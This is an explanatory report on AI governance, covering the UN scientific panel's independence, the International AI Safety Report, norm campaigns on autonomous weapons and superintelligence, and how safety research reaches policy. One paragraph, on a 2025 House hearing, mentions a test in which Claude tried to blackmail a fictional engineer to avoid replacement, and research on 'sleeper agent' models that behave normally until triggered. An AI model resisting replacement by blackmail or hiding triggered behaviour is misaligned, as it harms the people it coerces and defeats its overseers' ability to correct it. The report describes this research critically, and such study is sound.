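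The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they apply and throughout their term. It does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, and does not specify who reads them or when a member must stay out of a discussion. At the vote in February, Britain urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish the rules. In July, Tucker and colleagues found no itemised declarations of interests in the preliminary report and no published method for reaching conclusions.

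Tucker and colleagues compare the UN panel's approach with those of three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee that can tell members to step aside, because disclosure changes little without a rule on what happens next.

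The panel's funding raises similar questions. The Assembly told Guterres to support the panel from existing resources, at a time when the UN was short of money, and encouraged voluntary contributions, which it said should be public. The panel names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain as donors, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues point out that it doesn't disclose the amounts, the conditions or the split between cash and help in kind. Germany is also one of the three countries with two members on the panel. Publishing the amounts and dates of donations would let outsiders rule out a deal, though the overlap is not evidence of one.

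The critics have interests too. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. Both facts appear at the foot of the article, but readers get no comparable disclosure for any panel member.

The panel's defenders can make a good case that it is protected from interference by the UN or governments. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and according to the United Nations, the panel's findings need no UN review or approval. Staff who help with drafting are accountable to the panel for content. Tucker and colleagues say it is unclear whether the panel sets its own agenda, but Bengio told the Assembly that the members themselves chose the working groups' themes.

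There is less evidence about company influence. By 21 September 2026 the panel had published a critical assessment of an incident involving OpenAI's systems, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). This is some evidence of independence, but no panel member works for OpenAI. An equally critical assessment of Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft would be much stronger evidence that having an employee on the panel does not protect a company.

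At an event that day, a reporter asked about former AI company staff who had warned that AI could soon kill everyone. AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) quotes Barral's reply that "investing in fear is not that helpful." A Google DeepMind executive might say this whatever the evidence showed, so by Goldman's test the remark is weak evidence on its own. Ressa and Bengio, neither of whom works for an AI company, made related points about the tone of the debate. Bengio's call for a calmer discussion is the most informative of the three because he is known for his own warnings about AI.

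### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. The British government commissioned Bengio to chair it, instead of choosing 40 equal members through an open call. More than 30 writers work under him. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, who only comment on drafts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the second edition that the writing team had full discretion over its content and that the chair has ultimate responsibility for it.

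A government that nominates an adviser can object to the text through that adviser but cannot delete any of it. China, India, Ukraine and the UN appear on the published list of nominators, but the United States does not. Companies have a similar role. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, reviewed the 2026 edition, but none of the listed writers works for a company that develops leading models. This approach to company influence is close to what the Oxford group proposed for the UN.

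This design depends heavily on the chair, who can get deep expertise quickly by choosing well but may also reproduce a blind spot in the writing team. Several of the 2026 writers come from groups mainly concerned with severe AI risk, such as Apollo Research and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The team also includes Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, and his colleague Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser. Both are known for arguing that people exaggerate what AI can do. The UK government's procedural notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), provides for noting dissenting views when differences persist.

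In 2025 the British government gave notice that it would award £720,000 without competition to Mila, partly because the institute's founder, Bengio, chairs the report. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, a commentator's newsletter, argues that each of Bengio's posts may have proper rules, but nobody checks how they fit together.

The two reports have separate sponsors but are not fully independent. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two more panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the safety report. If both reports reach the same conclusion, an official should give it more weight than if only one did, but less than if the reports were independent. The reports differ more in scope. The 2026 safety report concentrates on risks from the most capable systems and leaves broader effects, such as those on human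 rights, to assessments like the UN panel's, so it covers its subject in more depth than the panel's broader report does.

### Expert groups in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules on company ties. It creates a scientific panel to help enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, including by warning officials about models that may pose serious risks. The European Commission selects the experts, who must be independent of every AI provider and publicly declare their interests. The four company employees on the UN panel could not join the EU panel while they kept their jobs. The stricter rule makes sense because the EU panel deals with specific firms that could face penalties, but it also excludes current staff who know how those firms work.

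| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the experts | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints | Britain appointed the chair, who leads the writers | The European Commission |
| What AI company staff may do | Join as full members | Review drafts | Nothing as members |
| What governments may do after selection | Hear briefings and respond | Comment through their nominees | Ask the experts to help with enforcement |

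Experts can still have interests of their own when companies are excluded. The EU had earlier relied on its High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had only four ethicists among its 52 members, to write general ethics principles. Experts in each industry then had to turn these into usable guidance. Gamerdinger and Willers studied that work in the insurance industry in *Solving AI ethics?* (2025), using interviews and internal documents. They found that the arrangement gave power to a professional group that could claim both technical and ethical expertise, and that its members strengthened their own position in the industry while producing a solution.

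Gamerdinger and Willers call this "instrumentalization from below", as opposed to politicians using experts to justify what they already wanted. Their study covers one industry, but it identifies a drawback of relying on people who can speak the languages of two fields. Collins and Evans would let such people take responsibility for combining the fields. If only one profession can do that, nobody else on the panel can notice when the combination happens to suit that profession. A selector can reduce the risk by choosing people with mixed expertise from at least two competing professions.

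### What government approval costs in time

Governments have the most control over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They help set its questions, review its drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. According to Oweke, its assessments take six to seven years, and the approval stage has become harder as climate change has become more political. A similar body on biodiversity, whose summaries governments also approve, takes about three years, so approval cannot fully explain the climate panel's longer timeline. Reviewing a large scientific literature also takes time.

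The UN's AI panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its report on 1 July. According to a UN transcript of the launch, Ressa said members had written the report in about a month and a half, and that its figures ran only to May, which already felt like a while ago. She cited a test of 2,500 very hard questions on which the best AI score had risen from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. A six-year assessment ending in 2026 would have begun more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

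Approving a report gives governments a stake in it, because they cannot easily disown sentences they have accepted. The United States voted against the AI panel's appointment and has not accepted any of its text. Speed also reduces checking. Oweke notes that the panel's short briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and the panel released its brief on the OpenAI incident as an unedited advance version. Officials who need an answer this year will have to accept less scrutiny, but they can apply the usual checks to the sources a brief cites.

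### What a UN seat shows on a CV

Someone who calls themselves a UN adviser on AI could mean several things. The 40 members of the scientific panel were chosen through an open call and a vote. An earlier AI advisory body served the Secretary-General from 2023 to 2024, and he also has a general scientific advisory board. In July 2026 the ITU launched an AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, and Paul Kagame, president of Rwanda. Common Dreams lists Amazon's chief executive among the commission's members. A seat on the commission reflects a person's position more than their research, but newspapers could easily call both it and the scientific panel "the UN's AI panel".

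An aide can quickly check the scientific panel's membership online, then ask a member which of the seven working groups they joined. Members ranked the groups by how well they thought they could contribute, so a member of the child safety group who gives confident views on cyberattacks is probably speaking outside the field they chose.

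## How norm entrepreneurs gain influence

Many people in AI governance mainly recommend policies, which members of the UN's scientific panel on AI are not allowed to do. Some of these advocates want to change what governments and companies regard as acceptable. Political scientists call such a person or group a norm entrepreneur. A norm is a standard of proper behaviour for a particular kind of actor, such as "armies do not shoot medics" or "companies test a model before releasing it". Officials often meet norm entrepreneurs as experts, and many of them are experts, but they can gain influence for reasons unrelated to what they know.

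### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide the life of a norm into three stages.

| Stage | Who drives it | Their motives | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, working through an organisation | Empathy, altruism, belief in the ideal | They persuade a first group of governments |
| Cascade | Governments that have adopted the norm, international bodies, campaign networks | Governments that follow want legitimacy, to belong and to be well thought of | Praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions |
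| Internalisation | Professions and officials | Training and habit | People follow the norm without debating it |

"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" uses Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, as its model of a norm entrepreneur. After seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859, he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaigned for the first Geneva Convention. Commanders were used to treating captured medics as spoils of war, and Dunant's group had to persuade them that they could protect the wounded and still win.

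A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that it rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took more than 80 years after the 1848 Seneca Falls conference to reach 20 states, about a third of those that existed in 1930. Another 48 followed in the next 20 years. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage movement, but afterwards some did. Support for banning anti-personnel landmines reached 60 states, also about a third, in May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 states had joined the ban treaty by the end of that year.

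It also matters which states adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, or if it has unusual moral standing. Britain and France made landmines, so their support in 1997 counted for more than support from a country without landmines. But not every critical state has to agree. The United States refused to join the landmine treaty, and the norm spread anyway.

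Finnemore and Sikkink call the one-third figure tentative and say that nobody has explained why norms tip when they do. Both their counts come from campaigns that succeeded. Many of the people who campaigned for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, but the campaign against alcohol never reached a tipping point. Drawing on other researchers, Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms spread best when they are clear and specific, and when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm that has an obvious cause.

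They also point out that people who promote a norm believe it is good. Slaveholders, for example, believed that slavery was proper. The term "norm entrepreneur" therefore implies no approval, and it applies to people who campaign against AI regulation as well as those who campaign for it.

### Persuading by principle and by knowledge

In the introduction to a journal issue on experts in diplomacy, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) describes another route to influence, through epistemic communities. These are networks of professionals with recognised competence in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Their members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. They gain influence when officials are uncertain, especially after a crisis, because officials who don't understand a problem may not know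 what their own interests are. Haas's examples include the scientists who advised governments on the ozone layer.

A norm entrepreneur tries to convince people that something is wrong, and may use facts to do it. An epistemic community has power because other people believe its members know how something works. Haas proposes a test to tell such a community from an interest group. If evidence undermined the community's beliefs about cause and effect, its members would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on. In the dispute over whaling, he separates the whale biologists from both the industry's managers and the environmental lobby.

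People often do both research and advocacy. Yoshua Bengio studies how models learn and has signed letters asking for policies. Finnemore and Sikkink describe ecologists who persuaded Mediterranean governments to create sea-cleanup agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticizes most later research for looking only at groups of scientists, although the concept covers other professions. In AI governance, lawyers and security officials may form their own epistemic communities.

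In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) argued that AI researchers met Haas's definition of an epistemic community. He worked at a Cambridge research centre on catastrophic risk and, as he disclosed, was an associate fellow of one of the institutes whose founding he counted as an achievement. He claimed that AI researchers had a strong set of shared beliefs about causes. That is plausible for the subjects he had in mind, such as biased or error-prone systems, because researchers had measurements of them. It is much less plausible for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because leading researchers disagree about whether it would be controllable. Officials are hearing from rival communities on that subject, so when someone claims to speak for "the experts", they should ask which experts.

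### Six means of influence

Renaming a practice can change how people judge it. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of campaigners against female genital mutilation, who made little progress while people called the practice female circumcision. In AI, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots chose a name that people can understand without training. It launched in early 2013, and by the end of that year the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful weapons, had agreed to discuss the subject. The campaign's roots go back to at least 2004, so the name alone doesn't explain that agreement.

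*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), written by a team that included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable models that could be dangerous. Within months Britain had a Frontier AI Taskforce, and in 2025 California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The term directs attention to the newest and largest models and away from others, such as a cheap system that wrongly rejects benefit claims.

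Open letters have been AI researchers' favourite tool. Belfield counts 4,500 AI and robotics researchers who signed a 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, and more than 8,000 people who signed another that year on safe and beneficial AI. The letters that got quick results were smaller. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university whose new centre had links to an arms company, and the university soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. The same month, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract. These signatories could withhold their work, which was scarce and expensive to replace. They also asked for much less than a treaty. The results may not last, though, since in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

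Founding an institute gives a campaigner a title, a salary and an affiliation that reporters and committee staff recognise. Belfield lists eight organisations founded between December 2014 and November 2017. A representative of one of them, the AI Now Institute, was the Democrats' witness at the House hearing of May 2025. An institute may move away from its founding purpose. OpenAI, also on the list, began as a non-profit and had become a company by the time Belfield wrote.

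Fellowships place people in government with outside funding. Bordelon (2023), in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and had placed others in federal departments. Horizon's money came largely from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz that also funds research on catastrophic AI risk. Two months later, Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supported a group of AI fellows in the Senate run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. Both articles show that the fellows had access, but not whether they changed what their offices did.

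Officials short of time may adopt text that someone else has written. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group is an unusually clear example of experts whose document influenced a law. It published ethics guidelines in 2019, and Belfield noted signs that EU regulation would build on the group's work. The AI Act of 2024 names the guidelines in its preamble and lists their seven principles. Several of these, including human oversight and transparency, have counterparts in the Act's binding rules for high-risk systems.

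That group also benefited from arriving early. Belfield adopts Cross's idea that expert communities are more persuasive in the early or technical phases of policymaking, before politicians have taken sides. He credits activism in 2015 with helping to set the terms governments later used in their national AI strategies, and predicted in 2020 that the opportunity for influence would shrink as the issue became more political. The issue did become more political, but he also expected new AI capabilities to keep creating problems on which nobody had yet taken a position, as ChatGPT did in 2022.

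### The campaign against autonomous weapons

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launches | Parties to the weapons convention agree to discuss the subject |
| 2015 | Researchers publish their open letter | The talks later move to a formal group of government experts |
| Late 2023 | 164 states back a UN resolution led by Austria | Parties to the convention ask the expert group to draft elements of an agreement |
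| September 2025 | Brazil speaks for 42 countries | They call the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations |
| September 2026 | Parties finish Dutch-led talks on the draft | 128 countries agree on a text |
| October 2026 | 163 states back a new UN resolution | The vote adds to the pressure but binds nobody |
| November 2026 | The convention holds its five-yearly review | No mandate for a treaty, and two more years of drafting |

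UN resolutions on autonomous weapons have drawn broad and steady support. The ICRC reported 164 votes in 2023, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163. But a government gives up very little by voting for a General Assembly resolution, and the total has not grown in three years.

Officials can easily confuse these votes with votes on related subjects. In November 2025, a General Assembly committee approved two resolutions on military AI that do not concern a ban on autonomous weapons. One, on military AI in general, passed by 166 votes to 5, and the other, on AI in nuclear command systems, passed by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

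The expert group made progress through a "rolling text", which the Netherlands, as chair, has presented and revised since 2024. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported using it as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch foreign minister then announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text, as reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention has 128 parties, but they had agreed only on the elements of an instrument and had not decided whether it would be binding.

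In 2023 the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. They renewed the call in August 2026. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* quotes their warning that a race toward greater autonomy was "already well underway". The ICRC had asked states to strengthen the draft, pass another UN resolution and open negotiations at the November review. States agreed on a text and passed a resolution, but did not open negotiations.

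The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The parties told the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 but put off deciding whether it would be a treaty. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted it. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to Russia in particular.

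Finnemore and Sikkink's rule of thumb is that a norm tips once about a third of states adopt it. By that measure, the norm of restricting autonomous weapons should have tipped. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument in November, just over half of the UN's members. Jurist describes the same 98 more loosely, as supporting a treaty or being open to negotiating one, but even a much lower count would exceed a third. The seven states leading the push were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of them a major military power.

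Campaigners against landmines faced the same consensus rule, and sympathetic governments got around it by negotiating outside the convention, starting in Ottawa in 1996. Governments could do the same for autonomous weapons and would probably get a treaty sooner, but without the states most likely to build them. Landmine campaigners also had photographs of victims, whereas Belfield noted in 2020 that the lack of data on humanitarian harm from autonomous weapons made a ban harder to argue for.

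### From a pause to a ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that had organised the 2015 letter on weapons, published its call for a pause in March 2023. Signatories asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not agree. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading developer announced a pause. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company that July.

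Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It proposed no policy, which made it easier to sign, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared at a British summit that the most capable models could cause serious, "even catastrophic", harm. Governments accepted the problem much sooner than the remedy. The timing fits the campaign's claim of success, but ChatGPT was also alarming officials directly.

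In October 2025 a new statement from the Future of Life Institute went further than the pause letter, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, signed this one with Bengio, and so did figures as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Barack Obama. Such a wide coalition is good evidence that the concern crosses party lines, but most of the famous signatories cannot judge the technology, so the coalition is weak evidence about it.

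In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the definitions were far too broad. The objection matters whether or not one supports a ban, because a norm without a clear definition is hard to follow or enforce. In November Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. Newsweek reported that Sanders again demanded a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December.

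The bill has not become law. In three and a half years, the campaign has moved from a letter to companies to a bill in one legislature, so it is still in the emergence stage. The one-third rule doesn't help much in predicting what comes next, because most countries have no company close to building superintelligence, and 65 governments could ban it without affecting anyone's research. The United States and China are the critical states, and if either rejected a ban, the other would have a strong reason to refuse it too.

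### Campaigns against regulation

Opponents of regulation also have a norm, that governments should let people build new technology without asking permission first. Adam Thierer, the R Street Institute analyst who testified at the May 2025 House hearing, has promoted it for more than a decade as "permissionless innovation".

Thierer's camp has used most of the same means. It named a problem, the "patchwork" of state AI laws, and R Street gave it a platform. In May 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium" on new AI rules, and a year later the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July 2025. That December President Trump revived the effort in a different form, directing the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court.

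This camp also has more money than think tanks alone could raise. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports industry-friendly candidates, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that since 2022 many policymakers have come to believe that removing safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance. He replies that AI capabilities spread too fast for any lead to last, and that stricter environmental standards produced successful carmakers instead of killing the industry. He thinks the belief survives because it serves powerful interests. That may be so, but a belief can serve powerful interests and still be true, and opponents of AI safety groups make the same accusation against them. His claim that leads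 don't last is more useful to officials because they can check it.

Companies also write bills. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators of AI models would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

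Anthropic presents itself as the most safety-minded of the large developers, and it would have been subject to the law it was drafting. A company in that position may sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version it can accept. Campaign groups also draft bills. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Legislators need draft text, and specialists write it better than generalists. Secrecy is the problem, because it keeps people with opposing interests from looking for clauses that favour the author. An aide who receives a draft can ask who else has seen it and send it to a critic.

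Yew and Judge (2025) make the broader charge in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use safety and privacy technology itself to influence law. They describe two ways this happens. In the first, a company adopts a technique such as synthetic data (artificial records that stand in for real ones) and argues that data protection rules no longer apply. In the second, it promotes its own evaluations and voluntary standards so that regulators rely on those instead of writing their own. Such technology may give people some protection while reducing oversight.

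Yew and Judge argue from examples, so they show that safety claims can be used to resist regulation but not how often this happens. Their argument applies best to claims that come with a request. If a company says its tests find dangerous abilities, a regulator needs to check the tests. If the company adds that a law is therefore unnecessary, the regulator should also ask who could make it continue testing if testing became expensive. The argument doesn't show that the tests are bad, and a regulator who dismissed all company safety work because of it would lose a source of evidence.

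### Do funded networks manufacture experts?

Critics of the safety movement say that a few donors created its experts. In their account, a foundation pays for a researcher's doctorate, the institute that then hires them, the fellowship that places them in a Senate office and the conference where that office finds its next adviser. Recognition that looks independent may therefore all depend on one funder. Critics of the industry say the same about companies that pay for university posts, think tanks and Senate fellows.

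Defenders reply that policy fields have always grown like this, and that someone has to pay people to study a subject before governments realise they need it. The history of law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, supports both sides. The conservative John M. Olin Foundation spent tens of millions of dollars establishing the subject in American law schools, and it is now an ordinary part of legal scholarship. Businesses and foundations also funded economics courses for federal judges, about 40 percent of whom had attended by 1990. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, found that judges used more economic language and ruled against regulatory agencies more often after attending.

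The judges gained real knowledge, and it moved their decisions in a direction that many of the funders would have liked. The fact that every field is built this way therefore doesn't answer the charge. As with industrial selection in research, funding can produce excellent experts and still determine which subjects and views have many of them.

Officials can test a network's credibility in three ways. They can check whether some members have published findings that the main funder disliked and kept their jobs. They can see whether specialists with other funding cite the network's work, even if only to disagree with it. They can also look at whether members move on to ordinary posts in universities and agencies where the people hiring have no tie to the funder. If a network fails all three tests, officials should ignore the titles it gives its members when judging their work.

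### Telling influence from access

An adviser who has met a minister twelve times has access, but has influence only if the minister did something he or she would not otherwise have done. Advisers have reasons to confuse the two when they report to donors, and journalists confuse them when the list of people at a meeting makes a better story than the wording of a policy.

Haas and his fellow contributors looked for expert influence by comparing policymakers' beliefs and behaviour over time, and by comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. Either comparison is better evidence than a participant's memory. Haas also warns that officials sometimes consult experts only to justify a policy they have already chosen, so an acknowledgement does not show that an expert influenced the policy. But he adds that experts hired for this purpose occasionally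 get their own views adopted.

A change in a government's position can also mislead observers about who influenced it. The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. Klare points out that the second vote was in line with the views of technology industry leaders, who say that international controls threaten their work. But the presidency had changed hands between the two votes, and Trump had his own reasons, so an industry lobbyist who claimed credit for the second vote would need evidence beyond its timing.

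Documents are the best place to look for evidence of an adviser's influence. If an adviser's dated proposal contains an unusual phrase or threshold that appears in a later official text but not in earlier drafts, the adviser probably had some effect. The evidence is stronger if the official who accepted the idea had previously opposed it or suffered politically for accepting it, and weaker if several groups were proposing the same thing. An aide can ask an adviser who claims credit for a law to send the proposal and the law with the shared passage marked.

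Another sign of a norm is that people who break it feel obliged to explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink noticed that the United States kept justifying its landmines in Korea, which would have been unnecessary if nobody thought them wrong. The Irish Times (2026) reported that Russia and the United States now argue that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. They do not claim that machines may kill without legal limits. Campaigners haven't won a treaty, but even the governments blocking one accept that the weapons need rules.

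## How AI safety research reaches policy

Few legislators read papers on AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. They mostly hear about findings from other people's summaries, which can leave out the conditions under which the findings hold. Research reaches officials by six main routes.

| Route | How it works | What people easily lose |
|---|---|---|
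| Direct citation | An official document cites the paper | Later corrections to the paper |
| Think tank report | An institute restates the finding and attaches a recommendation | The line between the finding and the recommendation |
| Synthesis report | A panel combines hundreds of papers | Error margins, and anything published after drafting ends |
| Government testing institute | Public employees turn a research method into a test and run it on companies' models | Results that an agreement with the company keeps confidential |
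| Company safety policy | A developer promises safeguards once a model reaches a certain test result, and lawmakers may copy the promise | Outside control over where the line falls |
| Personal advice | A researcher tells an official about the work | A record that others can check |

Research often reaches policy through several connected routes. In September 2023, a Californian research group now called METR proposed that developers state in advance which test results would make them add safeguards or stop. Anthropic published a policy of this kind the same month. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. That year, California made these policies compulsory for the largest developers. Statutes don't list references, so a citation search would miss this history.

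Personal contact is even harder to trace. At a House hearing on competition with China in June 2025, where Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was a witness, Representative Neal Dunn asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail a fictional engineer. He also asked about a paper on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers them. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a post by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the exchange. Anthropic had designed the blackmail scenario to leave the model few other ways of avoiding replacement. Anyone who remembers only the blackmail will have a poor idea of how often it might happen outside a test.

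### How often official documents cite research

Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, looked for more than 18 million papers from 2010 to 2019 in Overton, a large database of policy documents. Only 3.9 percent of the papers had a citation there. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a project that tests how well AI models write policy briefs, includes a summary of the study with more detailed shares:

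| Papers | Share that policy documents cite |
|---|---|
| Published in 2010 | 6.47% |
| Published in 2019 | 0.78% |
| Reviews of existing research | 8.2% |
| Ordinary articles | 4.4% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 12.34% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.93% |

Most technical AI safety papers have two disadvantages in reaching policy, because they are recent and in computer science. But the study's figures end in 2019, before governments took much interest in AI, and cover only papers in the Web of Science database.

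*How does scientific research influence policymaking?* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws on nearly 10,000 policy documents on AI and more than 1.6 million links between those documents and research articles. It sorts the links into four pathways, according to whether the article's influence is direct or indirect and whether a reinforcement effect is present. Influence is direct when officials cite the article, and indirect when it comes through another document, such as a report by an international organisation.

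Research had an important indirect influence on policy, mainly through intergovernmental organisations. Research from EU countries mostly served those organisations and the EU, while American research supported policy both at home and abroad. Policy in various areas drew substantially on the social sciences and increasingly on the natural sciences. Citation links cannot show whether officials understood an article or would have decided differently without it. Ministries that all take a finding from the same international report are like Goldman's followers, who repeat a view without adding independent evidence for it, so an aide should count them as one source.

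In *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025) traced 230,737 papers that intergovernmental organisations cited between 2015 and 2023. They found that a small group of scientists, who often write papers together, dominated the flow of knowledge into policy. Ramirez Ruiz and Senninger studied 1.2 million policy documents from 185 countries and found that the great majority of the foreign evidence came from richer countries, even in documents written by governments of poorer ones. Neither study can show whether the most cited researchers were the best or only the best connected.

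### One measurement on its way to government

METR's best-known work is a chart of how long a task AI agents can complete. (An agent is an AI system that can act, for example by running code, as well as answer questions.) METR published it in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), and a later version of the paper includes models released after that. The paper measures tasks by how long they take people, to give outsiders a measure of progress they could understand.

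They assembled 170 tasks in software and AI research. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out a certain kind of file, and one of the longest was an eight-hour job to speed up a program for testing financial trades. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, ran each AI agent on every task about eight times, and fitted a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

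Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the agent's "50 percent time horizon", the value of *t* at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and its o3 model, released in April 2025, reached about 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

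Those numbers have three caveats. Horizons for 80 percent success were four to six times shorter. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and nearly all of METR's tasks were tidy and could be scored automatically. The people METR timed were also new to the work. When METR tried the method on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so a "two-hour task" may take an insider a few minutes.

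The finding reached an official report within seven months.

| Date | Where it appeared | How it read |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | METR's paper | Software tasks, half of attempts successful, doubling about every seven months |
| October 2025 | First update to the International AI Safety Report, body text | From 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, at 50 percent success |
| October 2025 | The same update, introduction | AI completes "some software engineering tasks that take humans hours" |
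| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report 2026, opening summary | Agents "reliably" complete some half-hour programming tasks, up from under 10 minutes a year before |
| February 2026 | The same report, technical supplement | 2.5 hours at 50 percent success, 20 to 30 minutes at 80 percent |

The body text of *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) rightly kept the success rate and warned that AI performed worse in other domains, but the introduction dropped the rate. In the 2026 edition's summary, "reliably" evidently means an 80 percent success rate, so an agent would still fail one attempt in five. A minister might accept that failure rate from a tool that drafts code for a programmer to check, but not from one that runs a hospital's records.

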